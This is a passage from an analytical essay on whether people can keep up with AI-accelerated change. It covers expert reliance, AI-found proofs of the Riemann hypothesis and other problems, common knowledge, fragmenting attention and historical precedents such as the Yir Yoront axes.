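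Collins and colleagues tested a version of this as well. When their AI could learn for itself easily and accurately, collective understanding rose substantially, even if people didn't check its answers. When it learned easily but was often wrong, understanding fell unless people checked. The effect therefore depends largely on what the AI is investigating. It can test a computer program thousands of times in an afternoon, but it can't learn how a town's employers now choose their staff unless those employers tell someone or let it see their records.

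People also have to be able to learn what AI discovers. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,155 participants. Players moved through a network and collected points, and the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. An AI program found this strategy in less than five minutes of training, but only one of the 600 people in groups without AI discovered it.

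In 15 other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were AI programs. Each later generation was made up entirely of people, who watched and copied players from the one before. Nine of these groups kept the strategy through all four later generations. In each generation of the 15 groups, about 30 to 50 per cent of people mentioned accepting losses when describing how they had played. Many had therefore understood the idea as well as copied the moves.

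Brinkmann and colleagues think people can adopt an AI's discovery if they would struggle to find it alone, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. In their experiment, the AI's strategy was simple enough to explain in a sentence, and players could see one another's scores. They contrast this with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Scientists use its results but haven't gained a new intuition for how proteins fold. Because the rules of the game stayed the same, the experiment shows that people can preserve what an AI discovers, but not that they can keep up if its discoveries keep changing the rules.

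An AI that makes discoveries may also speed up change, a possibility that Collins and colleagues leave to future work. In the simple version of Rogers' model, this needn't leave people worse off, because the average payoff depends on the effort of finding things out and not on the rate of change. Suppose AI made the world change ten times as fast, raising the rate of change, u, from 1 to 10 per cent, but halved the effort of finding something out from 0.2 to 0.1. The average payoff would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. But copying would no longer be worthwhile, so everyone would have to find everything out for themselves, and the population would spend about twelve times as much effort in total.

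## Relying on experts, and whether experts can keep up

In these models, people have to learn an answer before they can benefit from it, but in practice they often don't have to. An antibiotic can cure a patient who has no idea what it does to bacteria, because her doctor knows, or trusts someone who does. People have mostly managed well for generations with things they don't understand. Faster change might not trouble them either, as long as the experts keep up.

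### The streetcar and the price of tin

In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber said that a streetcar passenger doesn't know what makes the car move unless she happens to be a physicist. She doesn't need to know, because she can count on how it behaves and plan her day around that. Weber thought people in simpler societies knew far more about their own tools. He thought modern people were different because they believed they could find out how the streetcar worked whenever they wanted to.

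Rapid change could undermine both the passenger's ability to count on the streetcar and her ability to find out how it works. She can count on it because it runs today much as it did last month. If the company kept changing the routes, tickets and doors, she would have to keep learning how to use it, even though she could still ignore the physics. She can find out how it works only if somebody knows.

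In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how people can respond sensibly to events they have never heard of. If tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it, the price rises and manufacturers around the world use less. Few of them know why tin is scarce, and Hayek argued that they don't need to. He also argued that economic problems arise only because things change, so he meant his argument to apply to fast-changing societies too.

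Prices do this job well for tin, but they leave out much of what people need to orient themselves. A citizen can't learn from the price of tin who controls the mine. Prices also mostly reflect what is scarce now, so a student who looks up what programmers earn today learns little about what they will earn when she is forty.

Even experts depend on other people's knowledge. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. Some had built the equipment and others had collected or analysed the data, and none could have checked all the work. Hardwig concluded that either the group knew the result though no single member did, or each member could know it by trusting the rest. He thought it is more rational on many subjects to defer to others than to think for oneself.

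### When relying on others is reasonable

Hardly anyone worries about using a lift, and with good reason. Engineers understand how it works, and the building's owner can find one through the maker's name on a plate inside. If the lift sticks between floors, everybody notices, and the lifts in the next building keep running.

Trust would be riskier if any one of these were missing. If nobody understood the lift, or nobody could tell an engineer from an impostor, the owner couldn't be sure of getting it mended. If the cable could fray for years without any sign, passengers would go on trusting the lift for too long. And if every lift in the city stopped at once, there wouldn't be enough engineers to go round.

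Faster change could make each of these problems more common. Experts' knowledge goes out of date too, and no one in a two-year-old field has a long record of being right. Millions of people might buy a flawed new kind of pension long before the flaw showed.

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that experts understand only their own part of a technological society and are laypeople about the rest. An electrical engineer, for example, may know nothing about banking. Every part could have its expert without anyone understanding how the parts affect one another.

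Hayek's argument that prices make it unnecessary for anyone to understand a whole economy is less convincing when the parts are connected in ways that prices don't show. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its engineers withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, so they evidently understood the part that had failed. Airlines still cancelled thousands of flights, and most of the stranded passengers had probably never heard of CrowdStrike. The disruption was so large because many organisations used the same program and their staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

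### More papers, the same classics

Relying on experts also works only if they can follow their own fields. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already highly cited, and those papers stay at the top for longer. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received about 9 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 per cent when it published 100,000.

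Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too much to read fall back on well-known papers, which makes it hard for new ideas to get enough attention. Alternatively, a large field may have settled its main questions, or people may sometimes cite a classic out of habit. But if Chu and Evans are right, ten times as many papers wouldn't give experts ten times as many new ideas to master. The field would seem to be changing more slowly than it was, and an expert might give outsiders an answer that was ten years old.

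Researchers also have to check one another's work, and the amount of it has been growing faster than the number of researchers. *The Strain on Scientific Publishing* (2024), by Mark Hanson and colleagues, found that journals published about 47 per cent more articles in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of working scientists grew much less. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Some reviewers seem to be coping by leaving the reading to AI. The AI-detection company Pangram Labs estimated that 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another big AI conference, were written entirely by AI. Outsiders who rely on peer review therefore can't tell whether an expert has actually reviewed a particular paper.

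Mathematics had a milder version of the problem before AI could prove much. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow complained that few qualified people were willing to check long, specialised proofs carefully. He hoped AI would soon translate proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so that referees could spend their time judging whether a result was interesting. He also gave an example similar to Weber's streetcar, asking whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a good safety record.

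### What mathematicians did with 372 solved problems

Fortnow's hope came true in less than two years. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). An internal model produced them, and it solved fewer than a tenth of the problems OpenAI gave it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, put the average computing time at about three hours a problem. He wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

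His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked since about 2009 on one of the problems, the unique games conjecture. The conjecture is that for certain sets of equations, a computer can't efficiently find even a poor solution when a nearly perfect one exists. OpenAI's proof had passed a Lean check, but she told him the paper was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what one part of the construction was for, it had to piece the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

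She then spent nearly all her time for several weeks working on the proof with other leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she could explain its main new idea at a whiteboard. On 4 November she gave a public lecture to nearly 200 people, in person and online. It lasted three hours but left out one of the main steps, Aaronson notes in *My Christmas gift*.

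If each of the 372 problems took four specialists a month, the total would be about 124 person-years of work, which isn't much for a profession with tens of thousands of members. However, only a few people in the world may be able to read a given proof, and some of them will have several waiting. They also have to want to do it, and Aaronson worries that explaining messy AI proofs could be thankless work.

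Experts absorbed another result much faster. The exponential time hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in which a computer has to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a long formula true. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis said that no method could do fundamentally better: there is some constant c above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In the last week of October, OpenAI and then Anthropic published proofs that this is false. OpenAI's method needs roughly

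2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, leaving out some constants. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n it drops below any fixed c. It shrinks very slowly, though, and only about halves as n goes from a million to a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

By 28 October, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest method, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's proof to anyone who wanted to understand the result. A month later, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that there was now an even simpler refutation.

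Experts absorbed this result about as well as they can absorb any, and their understanding had effects that a certificate of correctness alone couldn't have had. Within days, another researcher noticed that the method also speeds up the simulation of a certain class of theoretical machines. Fortnow could explain that it doesn't improve on existing ways to plan a travelling salesman's route, because turning that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

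But the refutation also made some of the experts' knowledge out of date. They had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. Those problems may still be hard, but experts can no longer use that argument to show it. Fortnow's co-blogger had just published a book on the subject, which Fortnow called "badly timed".

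### An expert who trusts other experts

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2009. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs, at least for most inputs. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had found with an internal Claude model, and Aaronson is among those who now take that proof on trust.

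Aaronson wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had worked through it. Like Hardwig, he was relying on experts, although the conjecture was his own, and he said he was no longer an expert on it. His trust is reasonable by the same standards as trust in a lift, because he could name people who understood the proof, and four of them had already written an explanation that he could study.

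Someone also has to know what a result means. One computer science professor told his 137,000 followers on X that the proof had killed the dream of "quantum supremacy", the hope that quantum computers will far outdo ordinary ones. Aaronson pointed out that the proof only rules out a kind of quantum advantage that he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. It doesn't affect, for example, a quantum computer's ability to factor large numbers. The professor later posted a partial correction. The Lean certificate couldn't settle their disagreement, because both men agreed that the theorem was true.

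### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He published the proof only as Lean code, which runs to about 17 million lines. He had tried to produce a written version, but it came to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

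Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof but checked this one in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. They confirmed that the formal statement, which experts had vetted earlier, was the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two programs found that the theorem it proved was identical to the official statement. Several independent programs also checked the logic, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

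So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true. In hundreds of papers and books, they had already worked out what would follow if it were, and they can now treat those consequences as proved. But at the time they had little idea why it was true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

They have made some progress since. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. Number theory first gives an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. If the zeta function had a zero too far to one side, one of those sums would break the limit, so no such zero can exist. A known symmetry then rules out the other side and leaves the zeros on the line where Riemann expected them. The last two steps are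 fairly standard, and nearly all the difficulty is in proving the limit.

Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide he wrote with the help of three AI systems. It explains how the hypothesis follows from the limit, but it reduces the proof of the limit to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines of code, or 300,000 in a more readable edition. The compact version is more than two hundred times shorter than the original and has passed the same kinds of checks. It is still a lot to read, but mathematicians now have much less to explain.

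By early December, mathematicians had an outline of the proof and a certificate that it was right, but they didn't have a full explanation of the hard part. Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained the new ideas people had hoped for. Aaronson expects distilling them to take years, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Interest in the proof is high, and hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

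The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share, follow, and gain understanding from. By that standard, Alpöge's code isn't yet a proof. This definition seems too strict to me, and adopting it would change nothing for anyone who needs only the result, but De Toffoli and Duede are right that the code is missing something.

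Individual mathematicians have long worked without this kind of understanding. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but couldn't explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague proved it differently. He gave up on fully understanding some of the most important theorems in his field, including the PCP theorem, which dates from 1992. Irit Dinur found a much simpler proof of it more than a decade later.

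By that standard, two weeks without an explanation of the Riemann proof is not unusual. But people wrote the proof of the PCP theorem, so somebody understood it from the start, and Fortnow could have asked them. With the Riemann proof, even Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so there may be no person who understands the hard part, at least for a while.

### Code that nobody understands

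Programmers also have to distinguish between knowing that something works and knowing why, and they have no equivalent of a proof checker for most of what they build. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important part of a program is its programmers' understanding of why it is structured as it is, and so how to change it. He described a team that took over another group's compiler, a program that translates code for the machine. The new team had the full code, good documentation and the original group's advice, yet it kept proposing clumsy additions where the existing design offered a simple solution. The original group spotted these at once. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without that group's help, its good design was no longer of any use.

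If AI writes the code, there may be no original authors to ask. The Anthropic staff who stopped writing code and only check results could end up in the position of Naur's second team on their own projects. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who couldn't. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, and the AI users didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

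However, people who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment was small and lasted about an hour, so it doesn't show what happens to a team that works with AI for years. Such a team may not need to understand every line if it can test the program thoroughly and ask AI to fix it. But it would then rely on its tests to catch every serious error, and security flaws often go unnoticed until someone exploits them.

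AI has become very good at finding software flaws, and people haven't kept up with the repairs. Anthropic has used its Mythos model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on these projects. Anthropic records its findings in a public ledger, and five months into the effort, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 marked as fixed, across 113 projects.

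There are probably fewer real flaws waiting to be fixed than there are reports, because some of the reports are wrong. VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate entries in the ledger than fixed ones. When Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a program for transferring data, curl's maintainer found that only one was a real vulnerability. But somebody still has to read a false report before rejecting it, so false reports still add to the backlog of work.

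### Why some experts catch up sooner

In both software and mathematics, experts have kept up with AI in some cases and fallen behind in others. According to Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies pay people to repair their code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Open-source projects had fixed only 75 of the reported flaws by June, according to SecurityPal (2026), which sells security services to businesses. In mathematics, simpler proofs of the exponential time hypothesis appeared within days, but most of the other results from October still have no lecture or simpler proof, and perhaps nobody has read them.

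Part of the explanation is the size of the idea. One expert could rewrite the core of the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in a few days. But the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, according to a number theorist quoted in Torres' digest, so nobody starts with all the background.

Credit for explaining and checking work also matters. A mathematician who explains a famous proof can expect a large audience, but a volunteer who spends a weekend on a bug report can expect little recognition. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Terence Tao wants his field to reward explanation more and being first less. AI companies could also help by changing how they release results. When an Anthropic model found the crucial idea for faster ways to solve two classic problems, the company paid two experts to write up the work before anyone announced it.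 Aaronson contrasts this with OpenAI publishing everything at once and leaving people to race to explain it. Anthropic's approach gives the public something readable from the start, but it also lets a company choose who explains the results.

Mathematicians have another advantage that more funding can't give other fields. A theorem stays proved, and nobody is harmed if it takes ten years to explain. By contrast, a repair to a program has to work with surrounding software that other people keep changing, and attackers can exploit the flaw until it is fixed. Many programs also share the same open-source components, so one unrepaired mistake can affect thousands of organisations that don't know of the volunteer who maintains the code.

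A bank's new lending system or a hospital's new way of choosing patients is more like the software than the theorem. Nobody can define in a few lines what it means for such a system to be right, and evidence that it is wrong may take years to build up. The people who understand it best will often work for the organisation that sells it, and when a customer wants an independent opinion, all the other experts may still be studying last year's version.

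## How a shared picture of the world could break up

A patient can rely on her doctor to understand antibiotics, but people often have no expert to ask about what others know and will do next. A shopkeeper who accepts a banknote and a protester who joins a march both rely on guesses about thousands of strangers, who are guessing about them in turn. If people's knowledge of their society goes out of date, they may also lose track of what they can expect one another to know.

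### The soap opera on the loudspeaker

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that people need common knowledge when each wants to take part in something only if enough others do. He argues that public ceremonies are good at producing this knowledge. When people dance in a group, for example, each can see that the others are paying attention, because anyone who wasn't would spoil the pattern.

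Chwe thought television advertisers were paying for viewers to know that many others were seeing the same advertisement. Hit programmes provide this, so they should suit products that are more attractive if other people buy them too, such as a beer that a host expects his guests to like. Chwe looked at 119 brands on American network television in 1988 and 1989. Sellers of beer, computers and other "social" products paid about $10.20 on average to reach a thousand households, compared with $5.40 for products like batteries and cereal. But 13 of the 18 social brands were beers, and beer companies want to reach particular kinds of viewers. Once Chwe allowed for the kinds of people watching, the difference fell to $1.17.

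Chwe's *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015) describes more direct evidence from an experiment in rural Mexico. Eric Arias tested an audio soap opera that was meant to change attitudes to violence against women. It had no significant effect on people who listened to a CD at home, but it did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, where they knew their neighbours were hearing it too.

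This evidence comes from a single community, but it suggests that private explanations have limits. An AI assistant that explains a new law to each citizen separately is more like the CD than the loudspeaker.

Custom can also create common knowledge, but it takes longer. From 1982 the Nikolai Church in Leipzig, in East Germany, held prayers for peace every Monday from five to six. For years fewer than 1,000 people joined the demonstrations that followed. But the whole city came to know the time and place, and in October 1989 as many as 325,000 people turned up on a Monday without anyone having to organise them. A society whose habits changed every few months would have to rely more on announcements that everyone hears.

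### Persistent or stubborn

Psychologists use "shared reality" in a narrower sense, for the experience of seeing something the same way as someone else. In 1996 Curtis Hardin and Tory Higgins argued that this experience makes a private impression start to feel like a fact. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, set four conditions for it. People must have a belief or feeling in common, and not just behave alike. That belief or feeling must be about something. They must want to understand that thing or to connect with each other. And they must notice that they agree, so two strangers who hold the same opinion without knowing it don't have a shared reality.

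In the standard experiment, participants read about a man called Michael, who rarely changes his mind even when he should. They then describe him to a listener who supposedly likes or dislikes him. They tend to call him "persistent" if the listener likes him and "stubborn" if the listener dislikes him, and they later remember him the way they described him. In one version, some participants adjusted their descriptions for money or for fun, and did so even more than usual, but their memories didn't shift.

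Trust matters too. German students who spoke to a Turkish listener adjusted what they said but not what they remembered. *Shared Reality* (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021) reports that in later experiments students' memories also changed when three conditions were combined: the students actually delivered their message, the person they described was Turkish, and three Turkish listeners agreed about him.

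The shared belief does not have to be true for any of this to happen. In another experiment, pairs of strangers discussed ambiguous pictures online, and those who felt they were thinking alike were more certain of what the pictures showed. Couples also protect this feeling of thinking alike. When researchers told couples that they experienced the world less similarly than most couples do, those who had felt closest in outlook made more private jokes and expressed agreement more often.

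These experiments are small, mostly on pairs of people, and can't show what would happen to a whole country. But they suggest that people who can't make sense of the wider world will probably settle on an account of it with their friends and feel quite sure of it, rather than end up alone and confused, which is a common picture of the danger. Some might get the same certainty from an agreeable chatbot, though none of these experiments tested that.

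### How fast an overlap shrinks

Shared knowledge can shrink faster than individual knowledge. To use invented numbers, if two people each know a random 80 per cent of what matters, they have 64 per cent of it in common (0.8 × 0.8). If each knows a random 20 per cent, they have only 4 per cent in common. But if both know the same 20 per cent, they have the full 20 per cent in common.

The woman in the earlier model understood 500 of her 1,000 things when 20 per cent of them changed each year, and 200 when 50 per cent did. Two people like her who had learned different things at random would share 250 in the first case and 40 in the second. Her own understanding falls by 60 per cent between the two cases, but what the two people share falls by 84 per cent. The overlap also shrinks as the group grows. If ten people each understood a random 500 of the 1,000 things, all ten would share only about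 one.

Real people don't learn at random, because they follow the same news and work for the same employers. Suppose 100 of the 200 things each person knows come from a source that both follow, and the other 100 are random. They would share about 111 things instead of 40. If the source is famous, they also know roughly which things they share. So even a fairly small amount of common attention could preserve a shared picture while people's total knowledge shrank.

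### Topics that last half a day

People have to pay attention to the same thing for long enough to notice that others are doing so too. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter each hour in about 43 billion tweets. The average time a hashtag stayed in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics were about as popular at their peak as before, but they rose and fell faster. The researchers found a similar speed-up in a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, and several years of Google searches and Reddit comments.

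Suppose someone looks at Twitter once a day, at a random time, and every top topic lasts exactly the average time for that year. She would have seen 73 per cent of the top topics in 2013 and 50 per cent in 2016. The share that two such people would both have seen falls from 53 per cent to 25 per cent.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the speed-up with a model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention. People copy what is popular, get bored with it and move on. For a single topic with no competitors, and an audience that never forgets, the model gives

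peak popularity = K · r_p / (2 · r_c)

Here r_p is the rate at which people produce posts about the topic, r_c is the rate at which they consume them, and K sets the scale. The time a topic lasts is proportional to 1/r_p. If people produce and consume posts twice as fast, the peak stays the same height but the topic lasts half as long. In the full model, with 300 competing topics, changing this one rate was enough to reproduce the changes on Twitter.

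A good fit doesn't prove that this is the cause, and the Twitter data end in 2016. AI may also have made such counts harder to interpret. If programs write many of the posts, a topic can reach a high peak without many people noticing it.

The researchers found little or no speed-up in visits to Wikipedia pages or in citations of scientific papers. They suggest that popularity matters less there. So people may be changing what they talk about faster without replacing what they know any faster, which would make the findings less worrying for people's understanding of the world than for public discussion.

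### Audiences that split, and one that didn't

A topic can fade quickly and still reach everybody, so shorter-lived topics don't show that audiences are splitting up. The undated essay *The Future Is Weird* predicts that they will split up as software finds the content that best holds each person's attention, which differs from person to person, until no common culture is left. The author thinks only war, threats to human survival or direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres might still unite people. The essay's evidence is mostly about screen time, and some of it counts against this prediction. For example, more people use the gaming platform Roblox each month than live in the United States, and they can meet one another there.

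Network television draws a smaller share of viewers than it once did. Chwe quotes a 1998 estimate that the hit comedy *Seinfeld* had only a third of the audience share of the biggest hits of the 1960s.

People who used to argue on the same social media site now seem to be splitting along political lines onto different ones. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links that people shared on six platforms around the American elections of 2020 and 2024. On Twitter, the share of links to left-wing and centre-left sources fell from 64 to 44 per cent. The paper also compared which news sites got the most engagement, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. Bluesky, a newer and strongly left-leaning rival, was closer to the Twitter of 2020 (0.61) than Twitter itself was in 2024 (0.48).

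That would be a loss of common knowledge, since users of a single site can see what their opponents are seeing. But the study covers people who share political links, which most people rarely do. The researchers also didn't follow individuals from Twitter to Bluesky, so the match between the two is only suggestive.

Other research finds that algorithms have a weaker effect than many people assume. The review *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) describes a study in which Facebook's ranking of posts cut exposure to the other side's political news by about 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives, while people's own choices limited it more. The review also notes that counting each outlet's audience separately does not show how many people use several outlets.

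Two groups can use the same outlet differently. German-speaking Swiss users and the German far right both shared articles from the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Swiss newspaper. The Swiss users shared articles on a wide range of domestic and scientific subjects, while the far right shared articles about Angela Merkel, Muslims and refugees. Both groups could correctly say they read the paper and still be wrong about which articles the other had read.

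Major events can still bring separate audiences together for a while. *Longitudinal Relational Publics and their Discursive Overlap with Issue Publics* (2026) measured how much the output of long-lasting online groups overlapped with wider discussions. With other differences adjusted for, the overlap with discussion of elections rose from about 8 per cent for the groups with the youngest audiences to 29 per cent for those with the oldest. Age made almost no difference to the overlap with discussion of Black Lives Matter. So young people may have withdrawn from discussion of elections rather than from public life as a whole.

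The best evidence on AI itself is encouraging. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers of the *Washington Post* in the autumn of 2024. When readers searched the newspaper's archive, some got the usual list of articles, and others also got an AI-written answer above it that cited up to five articles. Readers with AI answers consumed 69 per cent more shared information, defined as the quarter of topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI. They also spread their attention over more topics, and the ten most popular topics fell from 41 to 37 per cent of their reading.

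Readers with AI answers consumed 82 per cent more information in total than those without, so they consumed more on shared topics even though those topics made up a slightly smaller part of what each person consumed. Nearly all of the gain depends on counting an AI answer as consumed once it appears on the screen. If only opened articles count, shared information reached 35 per cent of readers with AI answers and 37 per cent of those without.

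The experiment also used a single newspaper's archive, so everyone's answers drew on the same journalism. A general chatbot could send people to very different sources. A reader who gets an AI answer also can't tell who else got a similar one. AI search might therefore lead more people to know the same things while making them less aware that others know them too, much as the CD did in Mexico.

### The argument about "epistemic collapse"

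A more drastic worry than people knowing different things is that they will stop agreeing on how to find out what is true. In a 2025 post, since revised as *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a blogger argues that this is likely if AI brings a century of progress in a decade. The blogger thinks MacAskill and Moorhouse were too hopeful in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which warned of "epistemic disruption" but expected AI's overall effect on people's reasoning to be positive. In the blogger's view, if basic beliefs about consciousness, causality or even logic kept being overturned, people would lose the standards by which they judge new claims. Some would accept whatever AI told them, others would reject all of it, and most would swing between the two.

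Moorhouse replied in the comments that he doubted such discoveries would matter much, because philosophers already disagree about causality and consciousness, and nobody has to settle those questions to understand American politics. People who believe the Earth is a few thousand years old mostly live ordinary lives. He argued that people are freest to hold wild views when being wrong has little effect on them. They are usually right about which side of the road to drive on, because that does affect them. On most other questions they defer to people who have looked into them, as he does about the Earth going round the Sun.

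The blogger accepted much of this but thought technology might end what Moorhouse called a "happy coincidence" between what people get right and what matters to them. If some people enhanced their brains or connected them to AI, they might build systems that nobody else could use. The blogger also argued that people can sensibly defer only to sources that have existed long enough to earn trust.

The blogger now calls much of the post's language "overly dramatic". He or she is 70 per cent confident that epistemic collapse would happen during an intelligence explosion, but only 30 per cent confident in the post's specific claims. It can be reasonable to trust a conclusion more than any one argument for it, but readers can judge this conclusion only by the arguments given. In March 2026 the blogger added that society could probably avoid a collapse if it adopted certain AI tools for collective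 reasoning, but called that condition "a big if".

I think Moorhouse is right about logic and consciousness. A new theory of causality wouldn't stop anyone from checking a train timetable. The argument about enhanced brains depends on technology that doesn't exist, although a milder version needs only today's AI. A benefits office could design its forms for people whose AI agents fill them in, and leave everyone else struggling.

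The point about trust also still holds, for the same reasons that experts are hard to judge in a new field. Moorhouse's example of driving applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because many mistakes take much longer to show than driving on the wrong side of the road. And a voter who is wrong about the economy suffers almost no personal harm from the mistake, even if the country is badly harmed when millions make it.

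### Agreeing that AI is too fast

People might see AI itself very differently from one another. In October 2026 the American polling centre AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A majority view like this may be useful, because Higgins and colleagues suggest that divided groups could start by agreeing on what deserves attention, which they call "shared relevance", before they try to agree on anything else.

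But people can agree that AI is moving too fast while picturing different things. One person may be thinking of a chatbot that gets voting dates wrong, and another of a system that proves theorems. For a while, most ChatGPT users were judging AI by a weaker model than the "thinking" models they could have chosen. Interviews by Anthis and colleagues showed that even people who work in AI react to its pace in different ways. People could argue about AI for a long time before noticing that they had different systems in mind.

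### Whether there was ever one shared reality

One objection is that no society has ever had a single picture of the world to lose. Enslaved people in the American South sang spirituals in front of their owners in which, as Chwe notes, "Canaan" could mean the North and freedom, so not everyone who heard the same song understood the same message. Slaveholders also tried to prevent common knowledge by banning gatherings of five or more slaves without a white observer. Network television in the 1960s may have been unusual in giving so many people the same programmes, and those programmes left out many people's lives.

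The objection is correct, and it means we can't simply say that a united society fell apart. But people can live together without agreeing, as long as they can predict how others will react. Chwe describes how a dispute over Islamic courts brought Nigeria close to religious conflict in 1976. The Yoruba, who were about half Christian and half Muslim, helped bring about a compromise. According to the political scientist David Laitin, the Yoruba had long divided politically by ancestral city rather than by religion. A Yoruba Christian didn't feel threatened, because she knew that her Muslim neighbours wouldn't treat the dispute as a call to arms.

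Rapid change threatens expectations like these even in a society that never agreed on much. People form them from long experience of how others behave, and that experience becomes less reliable when everyone's circumstances keep changing.

Some expectations can change quickly if everyone learns of the change together. Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the whole country switched to the right overnight. The switch worked because each driver could be sure that all the others knew about it. But it changed only one rule, and the government had spent four years preparing for it.

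## What earlier periods of rapid change show

Unlike Swedish drivers, who had years of warning about a single new rule, other societies have had to take in many changes at once, often with no warning. Their histories are better evidence than imagining 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade, because they happened. For each one, it helps to ask how fast life changed, who understood the changes, what happened to people's picture of the world, and what else was going on. The last question matters because rapid change has often come with conquest, disease or poverty, which can break a society even when change is slow.

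### Steel axes on Cape York

In *Human Problems in Technological Change* (1952), the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp gave a famous account of how a new tool upset a people's whole picture of the world. In the 1930s he had lived among the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people who hunted, fished and gathered on the west coast of Cape York in northern Australia. One of their most important tools was a short-handled stone axe.

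Any man could make an axe handle from local wood, bark and gum, but the stone for the head came from quarries 400 miles to the south, through a chain of trading partners. A Yir Yoront man gave his partner about a dozen spears tipped with stingray barbs for one axe head, but 150 miles further south one spear might be enough. Partners did most of their trading at the big dry-season gatherings for initiations and other ceremonies, so the trade gave people a reason to attend.

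The axe also showed who ranked above whom. Women used axes more than men did, mainly to cut firewood, but only men owned them, so a woman had to borrow one from her husband, father or older brother. She would say "your axe" but never "my axe". Younger men borrowed from older ones.

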